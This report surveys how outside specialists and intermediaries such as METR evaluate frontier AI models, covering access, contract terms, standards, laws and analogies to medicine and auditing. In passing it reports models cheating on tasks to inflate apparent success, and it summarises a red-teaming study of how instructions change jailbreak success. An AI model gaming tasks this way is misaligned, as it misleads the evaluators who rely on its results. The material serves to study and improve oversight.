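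An evaluator with black-box access has to look for rare behaviour by asking repeatedly. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer once in every 1,000 attempts. The chance of never seeing it in *n* independent attempts is 0.999ⁿ, which is 90 per cent for 100 attempts and still 5 per cent for 3,000. Someone who can read the model's probabilities may need far fewer samples to estimate the rate. Training the model further can also bring out abilities that its refusals normally hide. Sharing the probabilities has a drawback for the lab, because they can reveal details of the model's design, such as its size.

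Information from the lab helps evaluators interpret their results. If a model fails to answer a dangerous question, its system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) may show whether the model lacked the knowledge or had been told not to answer. Evaluators can also compare their results with the lab's own to find likely errors. If a lab reports only results obtained with safeguards on, the model would look less dangerous than it would be if someone got around them.

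Outside evaluators often have little time. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations, but Charnock and colleagues found that outside evaluators had one week with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. In a week, evaluators can run the tests they already have but can rarely design new ones or repeat those that went wrong. METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks but couldn't establish an upper limit on the model's ability without building harder ones.

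A rushed evaluator can also overstate a danger. Anyone who accepted GPT-5.6 Sol's apparent successes without checking for cheating would have overestimated the length of the tasks it could complete by a factor of more than 20. Similarly, a specialist who tests a helpful-only model without knowing what safeguards the lab plans to add can't judge how dangerous the released product will be.

Time, information and access to the model can't always make up for one another. Evaluators with only three days can make little use of a large set of internal results, and even if they know the training data, they may still miss a hidden behaviour that shows up only in the model's internals. During a long evaluation, the lab may keep changing the model and release a different version from the one the evaluators tested.

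Charnock and colleagues combine these options into three levels, from black-box access with minimal information to white-box access with comprehensive information. They based the levels on published evaluations, earlier research and discussions with experts. Specialists can refer to these levels when they ask a lab what access and information they will get, but the paper doesn't measure how many more dangers evaluators would catch at each level.

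### Reviewing tests that outsiders can't run

For gpt-oss, outsiders reviewed OpenAI's methods instead of running their own tests. OpenAI was testing whether a malicious user could train the model to reach a "High" level of biological or cyber ability, as its safety framework defines it. OpenAI argued that tests run without a major lab's infrastructure probably wouldn't have revealed the worst case.

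OpenAI published its response to the assessors' recommendations, so readers can see where the two sides disagreed, which a panel's median score doesn't show. Once OpenAI had released the model, the company's ownership of it no longer prevented an independent check. The remaining obstacles were money, computing power and skill.

METR's review of Anthropic's risk report shows how much a reviewer can learn from unpublished documents. Anthropic had relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees to rule out that Claude Opus 4.6, with modest improvements to its tools, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. It reported that no participant thought the model met this threshold. METR saw the questionnaire and found that the lowest answer was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50 per cent, so an employee who thought the chance was 45 per cent would have given the same answer as one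 who thought it was zero.

Anthropic followed up only with the five employees who had at first given a higher answer. One of them never directly answered the question again, but Anthropic still counted that person among those who thought the model fell short. The system card mentioned the follow-ups but not the missing answer, which came out only in Anthropic's correspondence with METR. METR also thought the survey's wording might have encouraged low estimates, because the key question came under a heading about abilities "we don't expect to see".

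### How scope and instructions shape the findings

Labs write instructions for outside testers too. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes how the company plans this work. OpenAI chooses testers to suit its goals and priorities, then decides which version of the model they will use. It gives them an interface and instructions, and usually a format for reporting findings.

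OpenAI's own teams generally set the first priorities for testing because they have seen early test results and know how the model was developed. The priorities included natural sciences and cybersecurity for GPT-4, and misinformation and bias for the image generator DALL-E 3. Outside testers can then suggest narrowing or broadening the scope. But OpenAI may never invite a specialist in a field it left out, and that specialist then can't argue for including the field.

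The interface also affects what testers can do. Testers who can query the model from their own programs can try thousands of variations, while a data-labelling screen steers them towards particular tasks. Ahmad and colleagues say that testers looking for new risks often get open-ended instructions. Testers of GPT-4o discovered that it sometimes imitated the user's voice without being asked, which testers working from a fixed list of harmful topics could easily have missed.

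OpenAI also decides what to do with the findings. It checks whether each example breaks an existing policy and, if no policy applies, decides whether to write one. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that testers and the company may disagree about what is acceptable. OpenAI can also build automated tests from the testers' prompts. For DALL-E 3, it had GPT-4 generate many more prompts from the ones testers had written.

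*On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, by Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), tests how much instructions matter. They reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, 38 of which used human testers. They then took instructions from five real exercises, including ones by Anthropic and the UK's AISI, and had a language model rewrite them for physical harm, psychological harm and harm to people's autonomy, each at three levels of detail. For physical harm, the broadest version named only physical harm, the next specified loss of life, and the most detailed asked for step-by-step directions for making the poison ricin.

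This produced 45 sets of instructions. The researchers gave each set to the same AI attacker, which used it to write 100 prompts and refine them against five target models. Another model judged whether each of the 20,812 usable responses was harmful enough to count as a success.

| Feature of the instructions | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Level of detail about the harm | Broad 18.3%, medium 16.1%, specific 17.3% |
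| Length | Short 18.0%, medium 14.9%, long 19.2% |
| Examples of the behaviour sought | Without 14.4%, with 21.7% |
| Definition of harm | Without 18.7%, with 15.1% |

Some differences were larger than these averages suggest. On GLM-5.2, the largest of the five targets, attacks for physical harm succeeded 13.9 per cent of the time with the broad instructions but only about 5 per cent with either of the more specific ones. Feffer and colleagues think naming a severe harm triggered refusals. A lab that asked testers only about ricin could therefore judge its model safer than it would have if it had asked about physical harm in general.

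The type of harm affected an attack's odds of success almost as much as the target model did. A typical change in the type of harm altered the odds by a factor of about 1.24, compared with 1.31 for a change of target model. Those factors would raise a success rate of 17 per cent to about 20 and 21 per cent. But the instructions and the target together explained only about 10 per cent of the variation in whether an attack worked.

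The evidence is stronger for the effects of harm type and level of detail, which the researchers varied deliberately, than for the effects of examples and definitions. Whether the instructions included examples or definitions depended on which of the five originals they came from, so those differences could be due to something else in the originals. The main patterns recurred when the researchers used a leading commercial model as the attacker, and again when they used it as a target.

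The experiment also had no human testers. A virologist might ignore a badly written instruction or ask what it meant, or might follow it closely because the lab is paying. The study can't show which is more common, but its findings support its recommendation to publish the instructions, or at least a description of them, with the results. Otherwise a reader can't tell whether testers found few problems because the model had few or because the lab had asked them to test the wrong things.

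### Which terms would change if specialists knew more

Contract terms depend on a knowledge asymmetry when the specialist would have bargained differently if they had known what the lab knew. For example, a lab could tell a virologist before they sign what the work is for, which model snapshot they will test, what earlier tests found and whether the lab might train on their prompts. The virologist might then ask for more money or a different snapshot, or turn the job down.

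The lab would still own the model, so it could refuse access before release, limit testing to a week and insist on approving anything the virologist published. METR understood OpenAI's right to block its conclusions and explained it to readers, but accepted the terms anyway. METR thinks it is reasonable for developers to check reports for sensitive information, and it had no other way to test GPT-5.6 Sol before release.

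A lab can choose the scope of a test because it owns the model, and outsiders find that choice hard to question because they haven't seen the early results behind it. Ownership also lets a lab demand secrecy about its contracts, which keeps specialists from learning what earlier ones negotiated.

Labs could easily close much of the knowledge gap by giving outside specialists a page, before anyone signs, that states the purpose of the work, the model version, any plans to reuse the material and how long the lab would take to review a publication. Terms that come from ownership are harder to change. For example, even a safe harbour doesn't entitle researchers to test an unreleased model.

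## Intermediaries between specialists and labs

A virologist hired for a few days can ask a lab what the work is for, but can't do much if the lab won't answer. An intermediary that deals with the lab every few months has a better chance of getting an answer. It can use that position to negotiate better terms for specialists, or only for itself.

### Translating, negotiating, keeping secrets and vouching

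SecureBio turned virologists' failed experiments into questions that a lab could score. Sometimes two organisations share this job of translating between specialists and labs. RAND's *Canary* describes a partnership in which RAND contributes its experience of policy research and METR contributes its experience of testing what AI systems do on their own.

An intermediary could also negotiate for many specialists at once. A lab can easily replace one virologist who objects to a contract clause, but it would struggle to replace fifty. There is little sign that any intermediary negotiates for outside specialists this way. METR has negotiated hard for itself, with advice from the law firm Neal & Leroy on the structure and terms of its agreements with four labs. METR can afford to do this, as its *Updates* page reports about $71 million in funding commitments in the six months to August 2026, but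 few virologists would hire a lawyer for a job that pays $100 an hour.

Intermediaries also hold confidential material, such as results that a lab would show to one trusted organisation but not to fifty virologists. This makes them a target for attackers. METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers stole a key for using public AI models and ran up a large bill in credits. In May, others probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through an access point that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes neither group got anything sensitive, but it regards both incidents as near misses. A lab could reasonably cite these incidents when refusing to share more confidential material.

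Finally, an intermediary can vouch for a result, or decline to. In August 2026, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR had also read the private version, which gave a central estimate just below two and described a higher figure as plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two", a correction that nobody could have made from the public version alone.

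These roles can conflict. An intermediary that keeps a lab's secrets has less to tell the specialists it translates for, and one that vouches for results may have to embarrass a lab it still needs to negotiate with.

### Six organisations compared

| Organisation | Main job | Who does the work | Money and ties to labs |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Vouches for risk assessments and holds labs' secrets | AI researchers and engineers, some of them formerly at labs | Donations and a small EU contract; no lab money, but free use of models |
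| SecureBio | Translates biology into tests | Biologists and biosecurity researchers | Non-profit; tests unreleased models and is an evaluator for Anthropic |
| Epoch AI | Translates mathematics into benchmarks | Researchers who measure AI progress, with outside mathematicians | OpenAI paid for the original FrontierMath; a philanthropy supported Open Problems |
| Irregular | Tests hacking ability | Security researchers | Labs are its customers |
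| UK AISI | Tests models for a government | AI researchers, with leaders who came from labs and universities | Public money; labs give access voluntarily |
| US CAISI | Tests models for a government | Government staff; its predecessor's head of safety had worked at OpenAI | Public money; labs give access voluntarily |

Staff who have worked at a lab know what to ask it for. METR's chief executive used to work at OpenAI and DeepMind, and AISI's chief technology officer led OpenAI's governance team. They have the fluency that Collins and Evans would want in an intermediary, but in AI rather than biology, so a virologist might still have to explain to them why a failed cell culture matters. SecureBio is stronger in biology than in AI.

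METR has the strictest published rules about funding. It says it has never accepted funding from AI companies, and it can't take donations made by their employees or at their direction. But AISI is one of METR's funders, so METR would be judging a donor if it carried out the review that AISI planned after its July tests. METR's policy is to disclose any conflict of interest it can't resolve, so readers could at least take this one into account.

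All six depend on labs for access to unreleased models. Irregular could also lose a paying customer by offending a lab. The government institutes are in a stronger position, because a lab that refuses them access might face a law that requires it. But for now, labs give them access voluntarily too.

### How METR designed the Frontier Risk Report

In early 2026, METR tried out a different bargain with four labs at once. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), published in May, assessed whether AI agents at work inside these companies could start operating without human knowledge or permission. The process had four steps:

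1. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw chains of thought. They also supplied non-public information, for example about how they used and monitored AI internally.
2. METR wrote a private report for each company.
3. Each company decided which of its non-public facts METR could publish, and could ask METR to anonymise them.
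4. METR wrote the public report and sent the companies a draft a week before publication. They could comment on it but had no right to block it.

The fourth step was an improvement because earlier agreements had required METR to submit certain reports for approval. METR also assessed each company over a fixed period, from 16 February to 16 March, instead of assessing one model before its launch. An evaluator on that schedule doesn't have to finish before a release date that the lab has chosen.

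The third step gave much of the control back. METR stated that, apart from exceptions marked in the text, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. But METR decided what counted as important, and it admits that the companies removed some interesting supporting details without any note to readers.

Companies could also withdraw for any reason, without METR announcing it, until they had approved some of their non-public facts for publication. Readers therefore can't tell from a list of four participants whether a fifth company started and dropped out. If companies with worse problems are more likely to leave, the industry looks safer than it is. The option to withdraw also gave each company more leverage in any dispute over a redaction, because METR could lose that company's whole contribution.

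METR explains that it offered the silent exit partly because its work depends on good relations with companies. For the same reason, it set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions and tried not to invite comparisons between companies on safety or capabilities. It also left out some unflattering claims that were "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to its assessment. Any careful writer would drop such claims, but outsiders can't tell whether METR also dropped flattering claims that were equally weak.

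METR stands by its conclusions and says the pilot wasn't designed to provide robust accountability. A reader commented under its summary that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation. That seems right for a voluntary scheme. But METR had some leverage, since four competing companies accepted a report that none of them could veto.

### What changed between August and October

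METR had tentatively planned to repeat the process in late 2026. The second exercise it lists, from August to October, was narrower. It covered only Anthropic and focused on how much AI was speeding up the company's research. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that a small team spent 11 weeks on the exercise and interviewed about 15 employees.

| | February to March | August to October |
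|---|---|---|
| Companies | Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI | Anthropic |
| Access to unreleased models | Yes | No, and METR didn't ask for it |
| Internal information | Use and monitoring of AI, trends in progress | Test scores, training metrics, staffing, interviews |
| Company's control | Approved which non-public facts appeared | Could redact non-public information |
| What METR said about redactions | Noted them only if highly relevant to its conclusions | Could disclose that they existed and whether findings depended on them |

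The biggest improvement was in the last row. METR published a table of the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss, so readers at least knew what was missing. But more was missing than in the pilot, when METR had reported few redactions that mattered. In the autumn, Anthropic's redactions covered most of the best evidence.

It had also become harder for the METR team to leave quietly, because Anthropic had announced in October that the team was there.

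The new terms didn't cover all of METR's work, even for Anthropic. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes say in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that they agreed to the review before the October announcement. They saw only Anthropic's internal risk report, and the company could veto publication, though it redacted nothing. That autumn, two METR teams were therefore working on Anthropic under quite different terms, apparently because one had started earlier. Specialists should still check which terms are in their contract after hearing that a lab has improved them.

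### Are the evaluators independent?

An adviser to ControlAI, a group that campaigns for a ban on superintelligent AI, has argued in an online essay that evaluation organisations do more harm than good. The essay makes three main claims. Evaluations are useless without laws that force companies to act on bad results, and they draw money and people away from getting such laws passed. Evaluations also put the burden on outsiders to prove that a model is dangerous, when companies should have to prove that it is safe. Evaluators aren't independent, because labs control their access and the terms of their non-disclosure agreements, and staff move between labs and evaluators.

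*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) responds to a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to embed evaluators in AI companies, much as some bank supervisors work inside banks. Gyges argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic could revoke any authority it has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to lab employees, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some lab staff. Gyges thinks METR would probably fail the independence rules that accountants have to follow.

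On the first claim, commenters answered that some laws exist, and that the European Union's code of practice already calls for outside evaluation. They also argued that legislators find it hard to require a test that nobody knows how to run, so building the expertise first may make a law easier to pass. This is plausible, and METR does advise the European AI Office. But nobody has shown what evaluators' funders and staff would have done otherwise, so the claims that evaluations crowd out regulation and that they hasten it are both still guesses.

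The argument about the burden of proof is stronger for some kinds of evaluation than for others. When an outside team has a week to look for dangerous abilities, and the company releases the model if they find none, the burden is on the outsiders. The burden is on the company when it has to write its own case for safety and outsiders review it. METR reviewed such a case from Anthropic in May and found that the evidence didn't support the conclusion. One commenter also pointed out that evaluators didn't create the default that outsiders must prove danger. American drug makers could once sell what they liked, and the government didn't make them prove both safety and efficacy until 1962, after a public outcry and decades of weaker rules. That is a fair point about where the burden came from, but a lab can still use a clean evaluation to argue that it needs no regulation.

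METR's own statements support much of the claim about independence. It has said that its need for good relations affected the pilot, and its chief executive once told an interviewer that its early work didn't amount to meaningful oversight, partly because METR had no formal authority to alert anyone. METR also may not fully meet Anthropic's standard for evaluators. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), an evaluator shouldn't hold equity in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. METR's free use of labs' models might count as operational dependence. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) also reports that Anthropic provides the embedded team's equipment and workspace.

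The evidence that evaluators are afraid to criticise labs is weaker. The ControlAI adviser says that insiders fear losing access if they speak out, but those insiders are anonymous and nobody can check their accounts. METR kept its access to Anthropic after its criticism in May, and Anthropic gave it more access in the autumn. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) went further and found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed one of the company's early warning thresholds. But METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, so nobody has yet seen how a lab would respond if an evaluator disagreed about that.

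Even with a more independent evaluator, the public would still be relying on someone's judgement. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that people are talking about "verifying" and "auditing" before there are settled methods for measuring the risk of losing control of AI. Cotra works at METR but wrote in a personal capacity. If the methods aren't settled, other researchers need to see the evidence to find mistakes, which they can't do when an intermediary can publish only its conclusions.

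### When the intermediary keeps specialists in the dark

Intermediaries can also create new knowledge asymmetries, as Epoch AI did with many of FrontierMath's contributors. They might do so out of carelessness, or because they fear that specialists will refuse or ask for more. A commercial intermediary also has a financial reason, because it knows both what the lab pays and what the specialist will accept, and it keeps the difference.

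Security rules can have the same effect without anyone intending it. METR has six levels of confidentiality, which cover its funding and its relationships with labs as well as the models. When it limits who knows about an unreleased model, it also limits who knows the developer's name. These rules are a sensible protection against leaks, but if an intermediary with similar rules asked an outside chemist to write a single task, the chemist might not learn which lab would use it, and so couldn't refuse to work for that lab in particular.

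Most of what specialists need to know before they agree to take part isn't this sensitive. An intermediary could give them the same one-page summary of terms that a lab could, without naming an unreleased model. If the intermediary's contract with the lab forbids even this, it could tell them that the restriction exists, much as METR now tells readers about redactions.

Researchers could test whether an intermediary had improved specialists' terms by comparing contracts for similar work, some made directly with a lab and some through the intermediary. A lab's praise or a long list of partners would not be enough to show an improvement. They could compare fees, deadlines for publication review and limits on reuse, and ask the specialists what they had known when they signed. The comparison would have to match specialists by experience, because intermediaries may attract better-known people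 who would get good terms anyway.

An intermediary could also test how much its recruits' terms depend on information they aren't usually given. It would describe a job in the usual way and ask each specialist to name a fee and any conditions. Before anyone signed, it would reveal who was paying, what the work was for and how the lab might reuse it, then let the specialists revise their answers or withdraw. It would then record how many changed their terms and by how much.

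## Rules and standards, and what older professions did

A written rule is harder to drop than a voluntary practice, such as an intermediary telling specialists who is paying and why. Since 2025, evaluators, labs and governments have written rules for outside evaluation, but most are too new for anyone to know whether they work. Medicine and accounting have used similar rules for decades, so their record offers some evidence.

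### Standards from evaluators and from labs

The AI Evaluator Forum is a network of evaluation organisations. Transluce's launch-event notice, *AI Evaluator Forum*, lists speakers from METR, SecureBio and RAND. The network's 2025 standard, AEF-1, sets minimum conditions for an independent evaluation. According to the summary in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026), evaluators need at least open-ended access to query the model, and ideally access to its internals. They also need enough time and computing power to explore, and control over the scope, the methods and how they present the results. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) say in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that people should not evaluate a company if they or their immediate family hold equity in it.

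AEF-1 binds only the evaluators that adopt it, and they can't meet its first condition without a lab's help. SecureBio, which helped write the standard, "requests" versions of a model without safety training. If a lab refuses and SecureBio thinks its access was too limited, it can only say so in its report.

*Third-Party Assessments* (2025), from the labs' industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, describes what the Forum's members do or have considered, and does not prescribe standards. Under these practices, developers use outside assessors "where appropriate", at times and depths that suit the test, and give them "only the minimum information necessary". Some assessors check the lab's own tests and others apply different methods. Specialists such as biologists appear mostly under a third heading, "supplementation", where they design evaluations for the lab's internal use. The paper treats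 them more as extra staff than as a check on the lab.

OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) is mainly about getting a valid result, with particular attention to the harness, meaning the tools, memory and control software around a model. OpenAI gives good evidence that these details matter. When AISI raised the amount of text a model could process in a hacking test from 10 million to 100 million tokens (short pieces of text), performance improved by up to 59 per cent. METR's estimate for GPT-5.4 fell from about 13 hours to about 6 when METR excluded successes that came from cheating. A biologist could use the playbook's list of hazards, which includes refusals, leaked questions and unsolvable tasks, to question a lab's test.

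But the playbook has no rules on publication, payment or conflicts of interest, and its 21-term glossary doesn't define "independence". OpenAI's list of what evaluators should report applies "subject to any security or confidentiality concerns", and the playbook doesn't specify who decides whether a concern is justified.

Under Galison's pattern for unequal groups, the labs would supply the vocabulary and the outsiders would supply the rules for using it. These documents fit that pattern only partly. "Harness" and "elicitation" are AI developers' terms, but AEF-1's language of autonomy and conflicts of interest comes from research ethics and auditing. Each side has also written its own rules, and has written most about the failures it worries about.

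### What evaluators disclose, and to whom

Several groups have proposed what an evaluation report should contain. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* asks for the purpose, the methods, the exact model and settings, the uncertainty and any conflicts of interest. Under this proposal, evaluators would give the public less detail than they give governments or the developer, so that a report on a jailbreak doesn't show readers how to do it. *STREAM (ChemBio)* is a similar standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, developed with 23 experts, including some from AI companies. Both are voluntary.

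The Canadian institute gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 74 to 89, so a rival that scores 87 may be no better. A panel of a dozen virologists is a much smaller sample, but a lab can report the panel's median score without a confidence interval.

Governments have also begun to agree on methods. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science has ten members, including the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union. In July 2026 it published *Best Practice*, which gives guidance on tests that software runs and scores. The guidance excludes red teaming, uplift studies and expert judgements of a model's ability, which make up most of what outside specialists do. Its recommendation to check automated scores against human judgements on a representative sample still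 concerns these specialists.

Nobody seems to have measured whether reports that follow these standards lead to better decisions. The reports also inform readers after the work is finished, but specialists need the information before they agree to start. SecureBio discloses its funding in every public report and forbids companies to train on its tests, but its published principles don't cover what it tells the experts who write its questions. Epoch AI's promise to tell contributors about funding and data access in advance is closer to what specialists need. Adding such a promise to AEF-1 would take little work.

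### What the law requires

The European Union's code of practice has the most detailed provisions on access. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* quotes its main requirement, that "adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations". According to Future of Life Institute (2025), a company doesn't need outside evaluators if its model is proven to be about as safe as a comparable one, or if the company can't find any evaluators after reasonable efforts. Otherwise, the company should give evaluators adequate access, which can include the model's internal activity, its chain of thought and the version with the fewest safeguards.

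The code is voluntary, and companies can comply with the EU's AI Act in other ways. Publishing it did not immediately change practice. When Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 about two months later, outside evaluators had spent far less time with the model than the code suggests. The European Commission may give itself much stronger powers. Under draft rules that Future of Life Institute (2026) reviewed, the Commission's own evaluations could include access to model weights and to everything a company's employees can see.

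American states have chosen weaker requirements, or later ones:

| Law | What it requires on outside evaluation |
|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Large developers disclose whether outside evaluators took part in assessing catastrophic risk |
| New York RAISE Act | Large developers describe how they use outsiders to assess such risks |
| Illinois SB 315 | From 2028, large developers undergo an independent audit every year |
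| California SB 813 | Evaluators can apply for state recognition; developers don't have to use them |

A developer that used no outside evaluators could comply with SB 53 by saying so. ZwillGen, a law firm, notes that developers can also redact trade secrets and security information. An earlier version of the bill went further. LegiPlex's summary of that version mentions annual independent audits. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, warns that without outside verification, the state may enforce the law only in fairly egregious cases. The RAISE Act has the same weakness. *Solving The RAISE Act Like a (fictional) New York Detective* points out that the act requires a description of outside assessment but not the assessment itself.

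Illinois's SB 315 requires frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to be audited and to publish summaries of their audits, according to MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). The auditors must be competent and financially independent of the developers, but the developers will commission the audits. There will be no evidence on how well this works until the first audits in 2028.

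Federal proposals differ on whether evaluators would need a licence, and none of them is law. Kalkar and colleagues describe two proposals that would require a licence. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a discussion draft from June 2026, would have CAISI license the organisations that audit leading models. The FRONTIER AI Act, in the version introduced in July, would have the Commerce Department license them and would require an assessment every six months. A draft that Anthropic circulated in Congress, which The Next Web reported on in October, would not require evaluators to have a licence. It would allow the government to act only on an imminent catastrophic risk, such as one that could kill at least 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage.

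Another draft, the SAFE AI Act, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, the news site Transformer reported in December. Anthropic and OpenAI had promised in September to admit independent evaluators they choose themselves. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends agreeing on access, confidentiality, independence and legal protection before evaluators start work, and rotating them so that they don't grow too close to the company. It also warns that evaluators' independence could be undermined if the developer has too much control over their notes.

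A licence could give an evaluator more authority, but a virologist who does a few days of evaluation work a year is unlikely to apply for one. Kalkar and colleagues propose that licensed organisations could hire specialist subcontractors but would remain accountable for the result. The specialist's terms would then depend on the subcontract, which these laws and proposals largely leave to the parties.

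### Does design without access make an evaluator independent?

Adan and colleagues found some evidence of why rules about access matter when they studied 12 African evaluation projects and three joint tests by government institutes. Groups that designed their own tests but didn't control the computing power, funding or model access were at most partly independent. In a 2025 joint test, for instance, Kenya's institute wrote tasks on fraud and phishing, but there is no record of it running the models.

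The result follows partly from how the researchers define independence, which includes the ability to run and continue an evaluation. Still, the work is divided much as it is when a virologist writes excellent questions but never sees how the lab runs them.

Kalkar and colleagues propose that the evaluator state what access it needs and that an oversight body judge whether the request is reasonable. If the company objected, an arbitrator would make a binding decision. The evaluator could also report that it was unable to reach a conclusion, so a company couldn't get a clean result by withholding evidence. This arrangement would be much stronger than a standard that lets evaluators complain afterwards, but it would need a law to back it.

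### The right to publish: lessons from clinical trials

SecureBio's principles let AI developers identify confidential business information before SecureBio publishes, but don't let them hide poor results. When SecureBio redacts something, it reports whether the redaction affects its conclusions. OpenAI's published contract excerpts give the company a broader right of approval. If an evaluator signed such a contract, the contract would normally override the evaluator's principles.

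Drug companies have used the same kind of clause. In 1990 Betty Dong, a pharmacist at the University of California, San Francisco, completed a company-funded study of the thyroid drug Synthroid and found that cheaper versions worked equally well. But the contract required the company's written consent to publish. Dong withdrew the paper in January 1995, shortly before a leading medical journal was due to print it, and it did not appear until 1997.

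In 2001, the editors of several leading medical journals announced they would not publish trials if the sponsor had sole control of the data or could withhold publication. Drug companies wanted their results in these journals, so the editors had leverage that no single researcher had. Universities could also refuse bad contracts on their researchers' behalf. Mello, Clarridge and Studdert surveyed 107 American institutions for *Academic Medical Centers' Standards for Clinical-Trial Agreements with Industry* (2005). More than 85 per cent said they would reject a clause letting the sponsor decide whether to publish, though half would let the sponsor draft the paper.

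The restrictions continued in some trials after the editors' rule. *Constraints on Publication Rights in Industry-Initiated Clinical Trials* (Gøtzsche, Hróbjartsson and colleagues, 2006) examined the protocols of 44 Danish trials from 1994 and 1995. Forty limited the researchers' right to publish, and none of the resulting articles mentioned this. Protocols from 2004, three years after the editors' announcement, had similar limits.

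A 2007 American law instead required many trials to post their results in a public registry, usually within a year of finishing. This can make results public even when a contract prevents the researchers from writing a paper. *Compliance with Legal Requirement to Report Clinical Trial Results on ClinicalTrials.gov* (DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, 2020) examined 4,209 trials that were due to report and found that only 41 per cent had done so on time and 64 per cent had reported at all. The government had not yet fined anyone for missing the deadline. Companies did better than universities and other non-industry sponsors, so commercial secrecy was not the only obstacle.

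AI evaluators could copy the registry. A lab would register each outside evaluation before it began, stating the question and the number of specialists, and later post the main result or a reason for withholding it. Outsiders could then count the evaluations whose results were never posted.

The comparison with medicine fails in several ways. AI labs publish their own system cards and don't need a journal to accept them, so editors have little power over them. Most specialists on a panel work as individuals, without a university office that reads their contracts. A drug stays the same while researchers argue about it, but a lab may replace a model within months, so a result that comes out a year late may be useless. Some AI results are dangerous to publish, which gives labs a legitimate reason for secrecy that the makers of Synthroid didn't have.

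### Who pays: lessons from auditing

SecureBio, like OpenAI, rules out payment that depends on results, but an evaluator may still judge a company leniently in the hope of more work. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, cite the example of Arthur Andersen, which audited the energy company Enron and also earned millions from it in consulting fees. When signs of fraud appeared, Andersen ignored them.

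Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which barred auditors from selling certain other services to the companies they audit. The act also created a board, now funded by compulsory fees from companies and brokers, to inspect auditors' work. It moved the hiring of auditors from managers to a committee of the company's directors, though the company still pays its auditor.

The reform made auditors easier to check without making their work reliable. In 2023 the board's inspectors found that in about 46 per cent of the audits they reviewed, the auditor hadn't gathered enough evidence for its opinion. The inspectors choose many of the riskier audits, so the rate across all audits is probably lower. *Frontier AI Auditing* also lists Wirecard, a German payments company whose auditors missed a huge fraud, as a warning that conflicts of interest and box-ticking persist.

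The best evidence against letting firms hire and pay their own auditors comes from Gujarat, India, where factories normally did this for pollution audits. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), by Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, describes an experiment with 473 plants there. For about half the plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other people recheck some readings. In the second year, they also paid auditors for accuracy. These auditors were 80 per cent less likely than those hired by the other plants to report falsely that a reading was within the limit, and the plants they audited cut their pollution.

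The researchers changed several things at once, so the experiment can't show how much of the effect came from the central fund. It does show that the changes together can work where a requirement to hire an auditor had failed on its own.

Koivula and Tlaie propose a similar fund for AI. Each leading company would contribute 0.05 per cent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. That is about $10 million to $50 million on spending of $19 billion to $100 billion. Even the lower figure would pay for about five laboratory trials the size of Active Site's. The fund would choose and pay the assessors, rotate them between companies and give them a protected way to report interference.

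Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum could start the fund, with an independent non-profit running it. Labs could presumably stop contributing if they disliked the results. Kalkar and colleagues want a law to make contributions compulsory. One body would decide who is qualified to evaluate, and a separately governed administrator would assign and pay the evaluators. Part of the money would go into a reserve for repeating disputed tests, and neither the companies nor the original evaluators could block its use. Kalkar and colleagues use Meta's Oversight Board to show the weakness of a voluntary version. Meta put $130 million into an independent trust for the board, but the trust still relies on Meta to top it up.

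A pooled fund would solve only part of the problem in AI, because labs could still demand control over publication in return for access, as they have with METR. Experts who score models also have less to measure against than accountants and pollution inspectors do. No instrument can check their scores, whereas a second inspector can test the same chimney again.

### How much confidence an audit deserves

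Even a well-paid and independent auditor may have to take a lab's word for some things, and readers need to know for which. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four AI Assurance Levels:

- **AAL-1** is the best of current practice. Auditors rely heavily on information from the company and can mainly judge a particular system. The paper counts METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk among the first examples.
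- **AAL-2** requires more non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements and a look at risks across the whole company. The paper recommends it as a near-term goal for the leading developers.
- **AAL-3 and AAL-4** would leave progressively less to trust. At the highest level, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but nobody yet has the technical means or organisation to work at either level.

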